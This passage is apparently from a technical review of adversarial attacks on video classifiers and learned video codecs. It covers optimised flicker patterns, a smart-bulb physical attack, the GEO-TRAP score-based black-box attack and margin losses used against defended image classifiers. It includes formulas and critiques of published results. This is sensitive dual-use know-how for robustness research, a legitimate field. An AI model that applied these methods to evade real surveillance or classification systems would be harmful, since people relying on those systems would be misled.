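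The online version uses a universal pattern and needs no access to the target codec or the video. The attacker computes the pattern using a substitute codec and public videos. The pattern is ten frames long to match the codec's groups of pictures, and random shifts during training make it time-invariant.

### Bits and picture quality

Chang and colleagues measure picture quality as PSNR, in decibels. Each 10 dB drop means the average squared error has grown tenfold. Every row of this table except the last comes from digital tests.

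| Test | Bits per pixel | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised flicker on DVC, strongest results | 2.23 times as many | 25.81 dB |
| Random offsets, average | 1.6 times | 10.47 dB |
| Universal pattern on unseen codecs, average | 2.34 times | 13.01 dB |
| Smart bulb, strongest results | 1.6 times | 6.5 dB |

The loss of 25.81 dB corresponds to a squared error almost 400 times as large, but much of it may come from the tint if the digital tests measured quality against the clean video, as the objective does. A pattern that stays at the 20% limit brings quality down to 14 dB even if the codec adds no error. The tint could therefore account for the entire loss if the clean video decoded at 40 dB, or for about 17 dB of it if the clean video decoded at 31 dB, the figure DVC reached on the test set in *RoVISQ*. Comparing the decoded video with the tinted one would isolate the codec's errors,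 but Chang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The bit count is better evidence that flicker disrupts prediction, because a steady tint of the same strength should add few bits. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from optimisation. Random offsets, with no optimisation, already made the videos 1.6 times as large on average. Chang and colleagues compare that average with their best result, 2.23 times, but a fair comparison would use two averages or two maximums.

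In NetFlick, the average increase on unseen codecs is larger than the maximum on DVC. This is odd, because a universal pattern made on one codec should usually do less damage to another. It did in *RoVISQ*, where universal noise that attacked both bits and quality increased the number of bits by 37.5% on codecs the attacker knew and by 30.2% on codecs the attacker didn't know. The unseen codecs in NetFlick may be more fragile, or the test videos may differ. Chang and colleagues don't name these codecs or say how many they tried, so the 2.34 figure needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

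### The bulb

For the physical test, Chang and colleagues used a Kasa KL130, a coloured smart bulb that they controlled over Wi-Fi. They placed it in the same room as the camera, started the online pattern at the 75th frame and plotted the bits and quality of each frame. The first frame of every group always takes more bits than the rest, so they compared only frames of the same type.

Unlike the first bulb experiment, this one produced numbers. But the numbers reported are the largest differences in the plot, and Chang and colleagues don't report averages over several scenes or a control with random flicker. The control matters because the bulb's best result, 1.6 times as many bits, is no higher than the digital average for random offsets.

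The difference between the 6.5 dB and 25.81 dB figures isn't a reliable estimate of how much a real room weakens the attack. A live camera has no untinted copy of a frame lit by the lamp, so the physical figure of 6.5 dB probably compares the decoded frame with what the camera recorded, in which case the tint doesn't count as an error. If so, 6.5 dB measures harm to the codec more directly, and it is still substantial, because it means the squared error is about 4.5 times as large.

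Chang and colleagues call the projected patterns imperceptible, but they report no test with viewers. Their usual limit is 20%, the level at which Pony and colleagues' universal patterns were visible.

### Misleading a classifier behind the codec

The classifier in NetFlick receives the decoded video, so the attacker has to compute gradients through both the classifier and the codec. The untargeted classification loss is

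$$C = p_{\text{clean}} - \max_{i \neq \text{clean}} p_i$$

where $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the probability of the label that the classifier gives to the untampered video after compression. For a targeted attack, $C$ is the highest probability among the other classes minus the target's.

$C$ differs from the flicker loss, although the two have the same gradient before the label flips. $C$ has no margin, parabola or floor at zero, so it keeps rewarding a bigger lead for the wrong class until that class has all the probability. A stopping point would have been less useful here anyway, because the compression part of the objective always rewards more damage.

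The table gives the offline success rates on the Jester gesture videos. All of these rates are for digital attacks, and Chang and colleagues report no classifier result for the bulb.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean videos | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 89.5% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| TPN | 90.5% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| I3D | 91.2% | 98.1% | 95.3% |

The last column is the most convincing, because the classifier's ordinary mistakes would rarely match the label the attacker chose. The success rate for any wrong label may include the roughly one video in ten that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Still, this attacker knows both networks and the exact video, and can shift colours by up to 20%. Pony and colleagues' average tint against I3D was only 1%, although their videos did not pass through a codec.

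The online patterns, made on a different classifier, are less successful, with rates of 83 to 86%.

Compression can erase attacks that rely on fine detail. In *RoVISQ*, Chang and colleagues tested the 2021 black-box attack by Li and colleagues, which uses the flicker loss with noise that varies from pixel to pixel. After DVC compression, the attack fooled I3D on 8.3% of videos at the lowest quality setting and 42.6% at the highest. Chang and colleagues attribute such failures to the loss of texture and fine detail. Noise that they optimised through the codec succeeded on 70 to 83% of videos, so fine patterns can survive if the attacker plans for compression. A uniform tint has no texture to lose, which should give it an advantage even without such planning. However, neither paper tests Pony and colleagues' original patterns after compression.

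### Flicker without a label to change

A codec's bit count, unlike a wrong label, helps separate the effect of changing colours from the effect of wrong colours. It also shows that flicker can do harm without pushing any model across a decision boundary. The bit count can rise gradually as the flicker gets stronger, and an attacker doesn't need a runner-up label, a margin or the flicker loss to raise it.

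Ordinary codecs have a related weakness. *Encoding in the Dark Grand Challenge* (2020) warns that small brightness changes over time, which viewers may not notice, can make dark videos much harder to compress at high quality. These changes come from filming in low light and differ from pixel to pixel. NetFlick reports no test on the older standards, H.264 and H.265. *RoVISQ* reports that its universal noise made H.265 use 73.8% more bits, but plain random noise added 62.1%, so most of the increase didn't depend on optimisation.

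DVC is also a weak representative of learned codecs. *High-Efficiency Neural Video Compression via Hierarchical Predictive Learning* (Lu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them with the reference software for H.265. For the same quality, DVC-Pro, an improved version of DVC, needed 113% more bits than the reference software, while the later DCVC-DC needed 41% fewer.

DCVC-DC may still be vulnerable to flicker despite its better compression, because it also predicts frames by estimating motion. Many newer codecs do the same, and *Boosting Neural Video Codec via Scale-Driven Online Flow Refinement* (2026) reports that their motion networks often fail on complex movements absent from their training data. Other codecs don't estimate motion. Mentzer and colleagues' design reconstructs each frame separately and uses earlier frames only to predict which compressed values are likely.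 Flicker could still make those predictions worse and increase the number of bits needed, but errors in one reconstructed frame wouldn't spread to the next.

Lu and colleagues tested something close to a flicker pattern by turning still photographs into 32-frame videos whose brightness pulsed with a period of two frames. At the same bit rate, their codec, which has no motion step, gave a better picture than DCVC-DC and the other codecs they compared. It also did better on all seven of their other artificial changes, including zooming and blurring, so the result may reflect a generally stronger codec on this kind of footage. The pulse was regular and had not been optimised, and an attacker who computed gradients through the new codec might find a pattern that it compresses less well.

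## Attacking a video model through its scores alone

For the optimised flicker patterns described so far, the attacker computed gradients inside a network, either the target or a substitute. Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can succeed without computing gradients inside any network, by sending versions of a video to the target and reading the probabilities it returns. They call the attack GEO-TRAP, short for "Geometrically Transformed Perturbations". It uses the flicker loss, but its noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it is not a flicker pattern.

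### Two queries for one direction

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can still test a direction by adding a little of a noise pattern to the video, querying the model and calculating the loss. They then subtract the same amount from the original video, query again and compare the two losses.

GEO-TRAP repeats this test in rounds. Let $x$ be the current version of the video, $g$ a running estimate of the loss's gradient, and $\pi$ a new random noise pattern. The attacker builds two probes,

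$$w_1 = g + \delta\pi, \qquad w_2 = g - \delta\pi$$

and queries the model on $x + \epsilon w_1$ and $x + \epsilon w_2$, where $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are small constants. The two losses give a correction to the estimate:

$$\Delta = \frac{L(x + \epsilon w_2) - L(x + \epsilon w_1)}{\epsilon\delta}\,\pi$$

The attacker subtracts a multiple of $\Delta$ from $g$. They then move every colour value in the video one small step against the sign of $g$, keep the total change within the limit, and start again with a new $\pi$.

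In the toy video, "ironing" leads "drawing" by 0.70 to 0.26, and $g$ is still zero. If adding a little of $\pi$ changes the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.27, and subtracting it changes them to 0.71 and 0.25, then with a margin of 0.05 the losses are 0.47 and 0.51, so $\Delta$ is a positive multiple of $\pi$. The estimate $g$ moves against $\pi$, and the video moves against $g$. This adds some of $\pi$ to the video, which is correct because adding $\pi$ lowers the loss.

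Li and colleagues' step-by-step listing for this calculation swaps the two losses. In the toy example, an attack programmed from the listing alone would move the video away from $\pi$ and strengthen the correct label, "ironing". Their equations have the right sign and their attack works, so the error is probably only in the listing.

For small probes, $\Delta$ is close to $-2\langle g^*, \pi\rangle\,\pi$, where $g^*$ is the true gradient and the inner product $\langle g^*, \pi\rangle$ measures how far $\pi$ points along it. The average of $\Delta$ over many independent random patterns approaches a multiple of $g^*$, but a single pattern gives a very poor estimate of the gradient's direction. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over 1,000 videos in the first round of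 each attack, it ranged from about 0.0008 to 0.002 across GEO-TRAP and three other search methods, with GEO-TRAP the highest.

For comparison, a single random direction with its sign chosen correctly would average about 0.001 on a 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels and about 0.0005 at 224 by 224, so the best search is only two to four times as good as a random direction chosen this way.

The attack can still work because $g$ accumulates. If the true gradient stays roughly constant, the similarity between $g$ and that gradient after $k$ unstructured random patterns is about $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $N$ is the number of colour values. At 224 by 224 pixels, 260 patterns bring the similarity to about 0.01. This is low, but each step changes all 2.4 million values, so a slight bias in the right direction adds up.

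### One noise frame, moved and scaled

Jiang and colleagues, who made the first black-box attack on video models, say that such attacks generally need a hundred times as many queries as attacks on images. To reduce the number of queries, they varied the noise in patches instead of single pixels.

GEO-TRAP draws random noise for one frame and derives the other frames from it. In the default version, each frame gets three random numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a scale. A 16-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels has 2,408,448 colour values, but GEO-TRAP needs only 150,528 numbers for the noise frame and 48 for the shifts and scales, about a sixteenth as many.

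The reduction applies to each $\pi$ separately. Every round draws a new noise frame and new shifts, and $g$ adds up the results, so the final noise can be more complex than a single frame that moves around. The recipe changes which directions the attacker tries first, and it helps if those directions tend to be closer to the true gradient.

Li and colleagues say they wanted to disrupt the "motion context" of videos. Their supplement includes a relevant test. The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks on Jester, the hand-gesture dataset.

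| Model | Shifts only | Scale only | Shifts and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 3,340 | 1,407 | 1,602 |
| SlowFast | 1,316 | 325 | 521 |
| TPN | 5,305 | 3,574 | 3,315 |
| I3D | 3,943 | 1,239 | 1,599 |

Scaling alone beats the default on three of the four models here, and on all four with UCF-101. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the attack's efficiency clearly doesn't come from shifting the noise. Allowing rotation and skew as well raises the number of queries on every model.

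Scaling changes the noise over time, so the motion explanation could still be right, but it also changes the noise within each frame. Enlarged noise has coarse blotches, and shrunken noise covers only a small area. Either could suit a classifier's gradient better than fine noise over the whole picture, and the success of Jiang's patches suggests that coarseness helps. Using one random scale for all 16 frames would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would keep the coarse noise but remove the change over time. Li and colleagues don't report that test.

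### What the flicker loss adds

Only the difference between two losses enters the estimate. Before the top label flips, the flicker loss is the true class's lead plus the margin $m$. If the lead is $d_1$ for one probe and $d_2$ for the other, then

$$L(x + \epsilon w_2) - L(x + \epsilon w_1) = (d_2 + m) - (d_1 + m) = d_2 - d_1$$

The margin $m$ cancels in the difference between the two losses. In the toy example, raising $m$ from 0.05 to 0.30 changes the losses from 0.47 and 0.51 to 0.72 and 0.76, but the difference is still 0.04. The attacker would get the same estimate from the gap between the two probabilities. The value of $m$ therefore hardly matters, and Li and colleagues don't give it.

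The margin can affect the estimate only if a probe's top label flips before the video's does. Suppose the true class leads by 0.01 in one probe and trails by 0.01 in the other. With $m = 0.05$, the full formula gives losses of 0.06 and 0.032, so the difference is 0.028 instead of 0.02. The direction is the same, but the correction is somewhat larger.

The main loop in Li and colleagues' listing stops as soon as the top label changes. The attack therefore doesn't optimise for a lead of $m$, and the wrong class may be only barely ahead. That could help explain why compression undid more than half of these attacks on I3D in the *RoVISQ* experiments, even at the highest quality setting, although Chang and colleagues blamed the loss of fine detail.

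GEO-TRAP also has no size penalty to reduce the noise after the label flips. It only limits how much each colour value can change, and it uses nearly all of that limit. In Li and colleagues' test on C3D, the lowest-quality frame in each attacked video had a PSNR of 28.30 dB on average. Noise that changed every value by the full 10 steps would give 28.13 dB.

So the parts of the flicker loss that distinguish it from a plain probability gap have almost no effect here. The loss is still weak on confident models, but less so than in a white-box flicker attack, because there is no penalty to balance against it and the video moves by the *sign* of $g$. A loss that is uniformly a thousand times flatter can therefore still give useful steps. The attack starts to fail when the difference between the probes is too small to show up in the model's output.

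### Scores or labels

Li and colleagues describe their black-box attacker as querying the model to collect "the corresponding predicted labels". The flicker loss needs the top two probabilities, so labels alone aren't enough.

If a service returns only a label, it labels both probes of the ironing video "ironing". The attacker then has no losses to subtract and learns nothing until a probe happens to change the label. This attack needs a different kind of search, and GEO-TRAP's query counts can't be used to estimate how long that search would take.

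Some services return part of the scores. If a service returns only the top label and its probability, the attacker can't compute the flicker loss but can use the log loss on the true class. The five most likely labels and their probabilities are enough to compute the flicker loss, at least until the top label flips. They may not be enough for a targeted attack, because the target label may be too unlikely to appear among them. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimals, small probes will often return identical numbers, and the estimate won't change.

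### Results on four models

Li and colleagues attacked four networks, I3D, C3D, SlowFast and TPN, trained on UCF-101 and on Jester. C3D is older than I3D and also uses filters that span several frames. SlowFast has one pathway that takes few frames to capture appearance and another that takes many to capture motion. TPN combines features at several speeds so it can recognise an action whether it happens quickly or slowly.

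The test set had one video from each of the 101 classes in UCF-101 and four from each of the 27 in Jester. Each untargeted attack could use at most 60,000 queries and change each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255. The table compares GEO-TRAP with an earlier black-box method that moves its noise along with the motion in the clean video.

| Dataset | Model | GEO-TRAP: success | GEO-TRAP: average queries | Motion-based: success | Motion-based: average queries |
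|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester | C3D | 100% | 1,602 | 99.0% | 4,549 |
| Jester | SlowFast | 100% | 521 | 100% | 1,906 |
| Jester | TPN | 92.4% | 3,315 | 91.3% | 6,269 |
| Jester | I3D | 100% | 1,599 | 99.4% | 3,029 |
| UCF-101 | C3D | 86.2% | 11,490 | 81.6% | 14,336 |
| UCF-101 | SlowFast | 98.8% | 1,547 | 97.2% | 4,673 |
| UCF-101 | TPN | 76.1% | 17,716 | 75.8% | 20,369 |
| UCF-101 | I3D | 97.4% | 4,887 | 94.4% | 7,400 |

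GEO-TRAP needs fewer queries in every row, by 46% on average. The best result is for SlowFast on Jester, where 521 queries amount to about 260 rounds at two queries each, or about 170 if the count includes a third query per round to check whether the label has changed. The saving is much smaller for TPN on UCF-101, and the success rates of 76.1% and 75.8% are practically the same with only about a hundred videos.

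The flicker loss can't explain GEO-TRAP's advantage over the older motion-based method. Li and colleagues describe the older method's untargeted loss as the probability gap cut off at zero, which gives the same estimates as the flicker loss until the label flips. So whichever loss they used when they reran that method, the difference must come almost entirely from how each method chooses its noise.

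The averages include failed attacks, which makes them hard to interpret. If every failed attack on TPN with UCF-101 used all 60,000 queries, failures account for about 14,300 of the 17,716-query average, and successful attacks averaged only about 4,400 queries. That assumption doesn't fit the results for TPN on Jester, where 7.6% of attacks failed. Those failures alone would bring the average to 4,560, but the reported average is 3,315. Some failed attacks must have stopped early, or the average was calculated in another way.

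A third method in the comparison perturbs only selected frames and regions, with no limit on the size of the change. It used fewer queries than GEO-TRAP against C3D and TPN on UCF-101, but it succeeded less often, at 70.2% and 71.8%. Li and colleagues note that its estimated gradient becomes zero after a while and it then stops querying. Stopping early lowers its average query count, so its counts aren't comparable with GEO-TRAP's.

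Query counts also vary by chance from run to run. When Li and colleagues repeated a targeted attack on I3D five times with a looser limit of 16 steps, GEO-TRAP's average ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries. The motion-based method's lowest average in the same test was 20,290. The supplement's comparison of different limits gives 9,110 queries for GEO-TRAP on this attack, the same as the first of the five runs, so the paper's other averages may also come from single runs. The large advantages are therefore believable, but a difference of 10 or 20% between two entries could easily disappear in a second run.

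### Targeted attacks and a possible failure of the loss

Li and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which minimise cross-entropy. They chose a random target label for each video and raised the query limit to 200,000. GEO-TRAP produced the target label on 92.6 to 100% of Jester videos. On UCF-101, the rate ranged from 40.0% for TPN to 95.0% for SlowFast, and the attack on TPN used 141,629 queries on average.

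On UCF-101, the targeted attack on C3D succeeded on 85.8% of videos and the untargeted attack on 86.2%. The similar rates are odd, because producing a chosen label should be much harder than producing any wrong label. Raising the limit to 16 steps increased the targeted rate to 98.0% but left the untargeted rate at 86.2%.

The targeted attack had more than three times as many queries available, which may be the whole explanation, but vanishing gradients would produce the same pattern. Once the true class's logit leads by about 17, its probability rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Both probes then tend to return the same flicker loss, so $\Delta$ is zero, $g$ stays at zero and the video never changes, however much noise the limit allows. Cross-entropy on the target avoids this problem as long as the program computes the target's small probability accurately, because the logarithm of that probability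 still responds to small changes.

The unchanged 86.2% success rate may instead have been copied by mistake from the results at 10 steps, since most of the other UCF-101 success rates for untargeted attacks at 16 steps are whole percentages. Rerunning the failed C3D attacks with a log-based loss or, more simply, checking how confident the model was on those videos would settle the question.

### Comparing searches is different from comparing losses

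In their supplement, Li and colleagues compare how closely four search methods approximate the gradient under several losses. They describe the flicker loss, the probability gap without a margin, the log loss on the true class, and cross-entropy for targeted attacks. (They say there are four losses but later refer to five.) GEO-TRAP does best under every loss. This result ranks the search methods within each loss, though a reader could take it as evidence for choosing the flicker loss.

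This is good evidence that the search method's advantage doesn't depend on the loss. It doesn't show which loss works best, because each estimate is compared with the true gradient of the same loss. A search could approximate that gradient very well even if following it were a slow way to reach a wrong label. The supplement doesn't include the test needed to rank the losses, which would keep the search fixed, change only the loss, and count queries and successes. Two of the losses, the flicker loss and the plain gap, should give identical results apart from random variation.

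A graph in the main paper shows a loss falling faster under GEO-TRAP than under the other searches. Its vertical axis runs from 3.1 to 3.3, but the flicker loss can't exceed 2, because the lead and the margin are each at most 1 when measured in probability. The graph must therefore show another loss, presumably the cross-entropy from a targeted attack, so it doesn't show how quickly the flicker loss converges.

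### Searching far fewer numbers

*Merry Go Round* (2022) describes a later attack that reduces the search much further by rotating the video's frames instead of adding pixel noise. The attack has to find only three numbers per frame, or 48 for a 16-frame clip, whereas GEO-TRAP draws more than 150,000 for each random pattern.

A flicker pattern has only three offsets per frame, so an attacker who sees the scores doesn't need random directions. They can change each offset slightly in turn and measure its effect on the loss. Estimating the whole gradient this way would take 49 queries for a 16-frame clip and 271 for I3D's 90-frame clips.

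In the run that Pony and colleagues plot, their white-box attack flipped the label after 40 iterations. The same steps with estimated gradients would take roughly 10,800 queries. That is within the range of GEO-TRAP's results, though on a different dataset, and a more efficient search could probably use fewer. Li and colleagues report no test of a flicker pattern, so how well one would work under their limit of 10 steps is unknown.

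The margin would matter again for an attacker who sees only the model's scores. In Pony and colleagues' run, the top label flipped after 40 of the 600 iterations, and the other 560 made the tint fainter while keeping the wrong label. At 271 queries per iteration, the full run would take about 163,000 queries, roughly fifteen times as many as needed to flip the label. An attacker who pays for each query might prefer to stop early and accept a more visible flicker.

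## Two-class margin losses against image classifiers

The flicker loss would work on photographs as well as video, because its only inputs are class probabilities and a margin. No published image attack seems to use its exact form, with a parabola between the tie and the full margin, though a formula this short could easily appear under another name. Several image attacks do use its core, the gap between the true class and its closest rival. Researchers have tested these attacks on far more models, and against more alternative losses, than the flicker loss.

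### The gap between two probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) to measure how well image classifiers resist attack. It maximises

$$L_{\text{pm}} = p_{\text{run}} - p_{\text{true}}$$

Before the top label flips, PMA's loss is the flicker loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. After the flip, PMA's loss keeps rewarding a bigger lead, whereas the flicker loss stops doing so once the lead reaches $m$. PMA doesn't need a stopping point because it sets a hard limit on the change to each pixel value and doesn't penalize changes up to that limit.

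Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) had already maximised the same gap in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, although Xie and colleagues call the loss novel. The 2020 attack, GAMA, adds a term that rewards any change in the class probabilities and fades to zero as the attack proceeds. The new part of Xie and colleagues' work is mostly the testing.

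Their simplest test uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of its gradient, then clips the result to the limit. A constant in the loss doesn't affect these steps, so PGD would take the same steps with the flicker loss as with the probability gap until the first wrong label. If the attacker keeps the first image that works, both attacks would succeed on the same images, and the PGD results for the probability gap should also hold for the flicker loss.

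### Comparing the losses on 29 models

Xie and colleagues attacked 29 models from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. All 29 had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the model to label the attacked versions correctly. The attacks used images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and from ImageNet, which contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. Each attack ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8 on CIFAR and up to 4 on ImageNet.

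For each dataset, the table averages their PGD results over the models. It shows the percentage of images that the models still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. DLR, the "difference of logits ratio", is the logit gap divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it.

| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit gap | Probability gap |
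|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 54.3 |

The probability gap was the strongest loss on all 29 models, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the logit gap is only about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 but more than 1.3 on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues link this difference to the number of classes, though the ImageNet models also differ in architecture and image size.

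They explain the advantage by splitting the gradient in two:

$$\nabla L_{\text{pm}} = p_{\text{true}}\,\nabla(-\log p_{\text{true}}) + p_{\text{run}}\,\nabla(\log p_{\text{run}})$$

The term with $p_{\text{true}}$ lowers the true class and lets any other class rise. The term with $p_{\text{run}}$ raises the runner-up in particular. The logit gap has the same two terms with equal weights. In the toy example of the ironing video, the weights under the probability gap start at 0.70 and 0.26, so the attack mostly pushes "ironing" down and only weakly pushes "drawing" up. When the two classes tie, the weights are equal and the attack concentrates on that pair.

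The exact balance isn't critical. When Xie and colleagues multiplied $p_{\text{run}}$ by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 in the plain PGD attack, the accuracy of the six models changed by less than 0.6 points.

### Using losses in sequence

If the probability gap works well because it starts broad and ends narrow, switching losses partway through an attack should give a similar benefit. The full version of PMA already switches within a single run, maximising only $-p_{\text{true}}$ for the first 25 of its 100 steps and the whole gap after that. The gradient of $-p_{\text{true}}$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_{\text{true}}$, and taking signs removes the multiplier, so PMA in effect begins as a cross-entropy attack.

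In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity directly tested the order of losses. They combined cross-entropy with DLR in APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They didn't test a probability gap. But one of their targets, a CIFAR-10 model with 92.44% clean accuracy, is also among Xie and colleagues' 29, and both groups used the same limit and 100 steps.

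| Attack on the shared model | Tested by | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 70.28% |
| DLR, after a cross-entropy start reversed (DLR start, then cross-entropy) | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 69.55% |
| DLR | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 68.23% |
| Logit gap | Xie and colleagues | 68.18% |
| Probability gap | Xie and colleagues | 68.00% |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 67.67% |
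| The same, with extra steps at the switch | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 67.44% |
| Full PMA | Xie and colleagues | 67.33% |
| Targeted DLR, several targets in turn | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 67.29% |

Both groups ran plain cross-entropy and plain DLR on this model, and their results agree to within 0.1 points, so the larger differences in the table are probably real. Replacing the logit gap with the probability gap gains 0.18 points. Starting DLR with cross-entropy gains 0.56 points, which is surprising because Al-Najjar and Jelasity use cross-entropy only in a short initialisation phase to compute a first gradient. The targeted attack is slightly stronger still but took about seven times as long as the untargeted ones.

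The schedule also accounts for much of the probability gap's advantage on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues compared PMA with an older attack that has the same two-stage schedule but uses logits. Averaged over the 11 ImageNet models, the probability gap's lead was less than 0.3 points, compared with more than 1.3 under plain PGD. PMA is still very efficient. On three of the ten CIFAR-10 models, it equalled or slightly beat AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks, while taking about 3% as long.

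The choice of loss may matter less on undefended models. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a logit-gap loss and report that cross-entropy performed similarly. I3D is also undefended, so a gain of a fraction of a point on adversarially trained image models is weak evidence about which loss would work best against it.

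### When a probability loss mistakes confidence for robustness

The weak gradients of confident models can lower an attack's success rate by far more than a percentage point. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how rounding affects cross-entropy gradients. Even a gradient that doesn't round to zero can be so small that the rounding error is as large as the gradient, which sends the attack in a poor direction.

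The remedy is to divide all the logits by the current gap between the top two before applying softmax, treating the gap as a constant when computing the gradient. This keeps the order of the classes but makes the model look much less certain. An earlier version, MIFPE, always rescales the gap to 1, while the 2025 version recalculates the best value at every step.

The table shows two of the CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues attacked. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, gives typical results. "Neural level sets" is another defence.

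| Attack | Accuracy left, TRADES | Accuracy left, neural level sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 81.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.21% | 79.12% |
| GAMA (probability gap plus fading term) | 53.38% | 79.69% |
| Logit gap | 53.94% | 40.07% |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits (MIFPE) | 53.27% | 40.15% |

The logit gap halves the accuracy of the neural level sets model, which would seem almost impossible to fool if tested with GAMA alone. The last row is the most informative because it uses cross-entropy again and changes only the scale of the logits. Cross-entropy can therefore fool this model, and its earlier failure to do so must come from the scale.

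The probability gap fails in the same way, because its gradient is also nearly zero when the model is almost certain. GAMA's fading term doesn't help much either, since it depends on changes in the same probabilities.

GAMA beat the logit gap on all 14 of the other CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues attacked under the same limit. A probability gap therefore tends to be slightly better on ordinary defended models but occasionally fails completely. GAMA also did about 5 to 8 points worse than cross-entropy on five models where the limit applied to the total squared change instead of the largest change. The loss may not be the cause, because Sriramanan and colleagues wrote GAMA's step rule for a limit on the largest change.

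Rescaling the logits could make the flicker loss usable on a confident model. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the slope of the probability gap is about 0.000000004. Dividing the logits by 20 raises it to about 0.02, nearly five million times as steep. But if the program resets the logit gap to 1 at every step, the rescaled probabilities never get close to a tie, and the loss doesn't show when the wrong class leads by $m$. The attacker would have to return to the model's own probabilities once the real gap is small. It would be simpler to start with cross-entropy computed from logits and switch to the flicker loss near the tie, which is close to the order that worked best for Al-Najjar and Jelasity.

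### Where the true class ends up

In all the results so far, an attack counts as successful if the top label is wrong. Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured how far down the model's ranking the true class falls in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. They attacked 1,000 images on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255. They argue that common losses are better at fooling the model quickly than at pushing the true class far down the ranking, because they move the image towards the nearest class boundary.

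Their own loss, relative cross-entropy, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from that of the true class. The softmax terms cancel, so the attacker maximises the average logit minus the true class's logit. This pushes the true class down without favouring any particular replacement. The table gives the true class's average rank out of 1,000 after the attack, and the last column shows how often the same images fooled VGG16, a different network.

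| Loss | Rank on ResNet50 | Rank after added noise | Rank on VGG16 | Fooling ratio on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 390 | 33 | 19 | 74.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 71 | 41 | 76.4% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 201 | 81 | 78.5% |

All three losses fooled ResNet50 on every image, so the fooling ratio doesn't distinguish them there. On VGG16, the fooling ratios differ by only four points, but the average ranks differ by a factor of four. The figure for the logit gap is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report about 390 in most of their tests but 55.5 in another table, though either number puts it well behind the other two.

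The flicker loss should leave the true class much higher than any of these. Zhang and colleagues' attacks kept going for 20 steps whether or not the label had changed, and even the logit gap goes on lowering the true class after the flip. The flicker loss stops once the lead reaches $m$. At that point, the true class can be outside the top five only if at least four more wrong classes have caught up with it. Those six probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

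$$6\,p_{\text{true}} + m \le 1$$

With $m = 0.05$, the true class must have a probability below about 0.16. In the worked example of the flicker loss, the lead reaches 0.05 when the true class has a probability of about 0.4, so the true class is certain to be second.

A bare swap is therefore enough only against a system that acts on the top label alone. If a person chooses from five suggestions, or an alarm goes off whenever "shoplifting" appears among the five most likely actions, the attack achieves nothing. GEO-TRAP has the same weakness because it stops as soon as the label changes.

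An attacker who needs to push the true class out of the top five could keep the flicker loss and replace $p_{\text{run}}$ with the fifth-highest probability among the wrong classes. The loss would then reach zero only when five wrong classes each lead the true one by at least $m$. That would almost certainly require a stronger tint. The margin $m$ would also have to be less than 0.2, because five classes can't each have more than a fifth of the probability.

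### Why narrow leads flip first

Some inputs need a much smaller push than others. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a simple limit on which labels a given push can change. Let $\gamma$ be the top class's lead in logits on the clean input, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that a perturbation makes to all the logits. If the label flips, then

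$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where $\|\Delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

To flip the label, the fall in the top class's logit plus the rise in another's must at least equal the lead. A change of a given size closes the lead most when it is split equally between only those two logits, which gives the factor $\sqrt{2}$. In the toy example, "ironing" leads "drawing" by 1. The attacker lowers the first logit and raises the second by 0.6 each, so $\|\Delta\|_2$ is about 0.85, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.2. This exceeds the lead, as a flip requires. If the attacker had moved each logit by only 0.4, the product would have been 0.8 and the label could not have changed.

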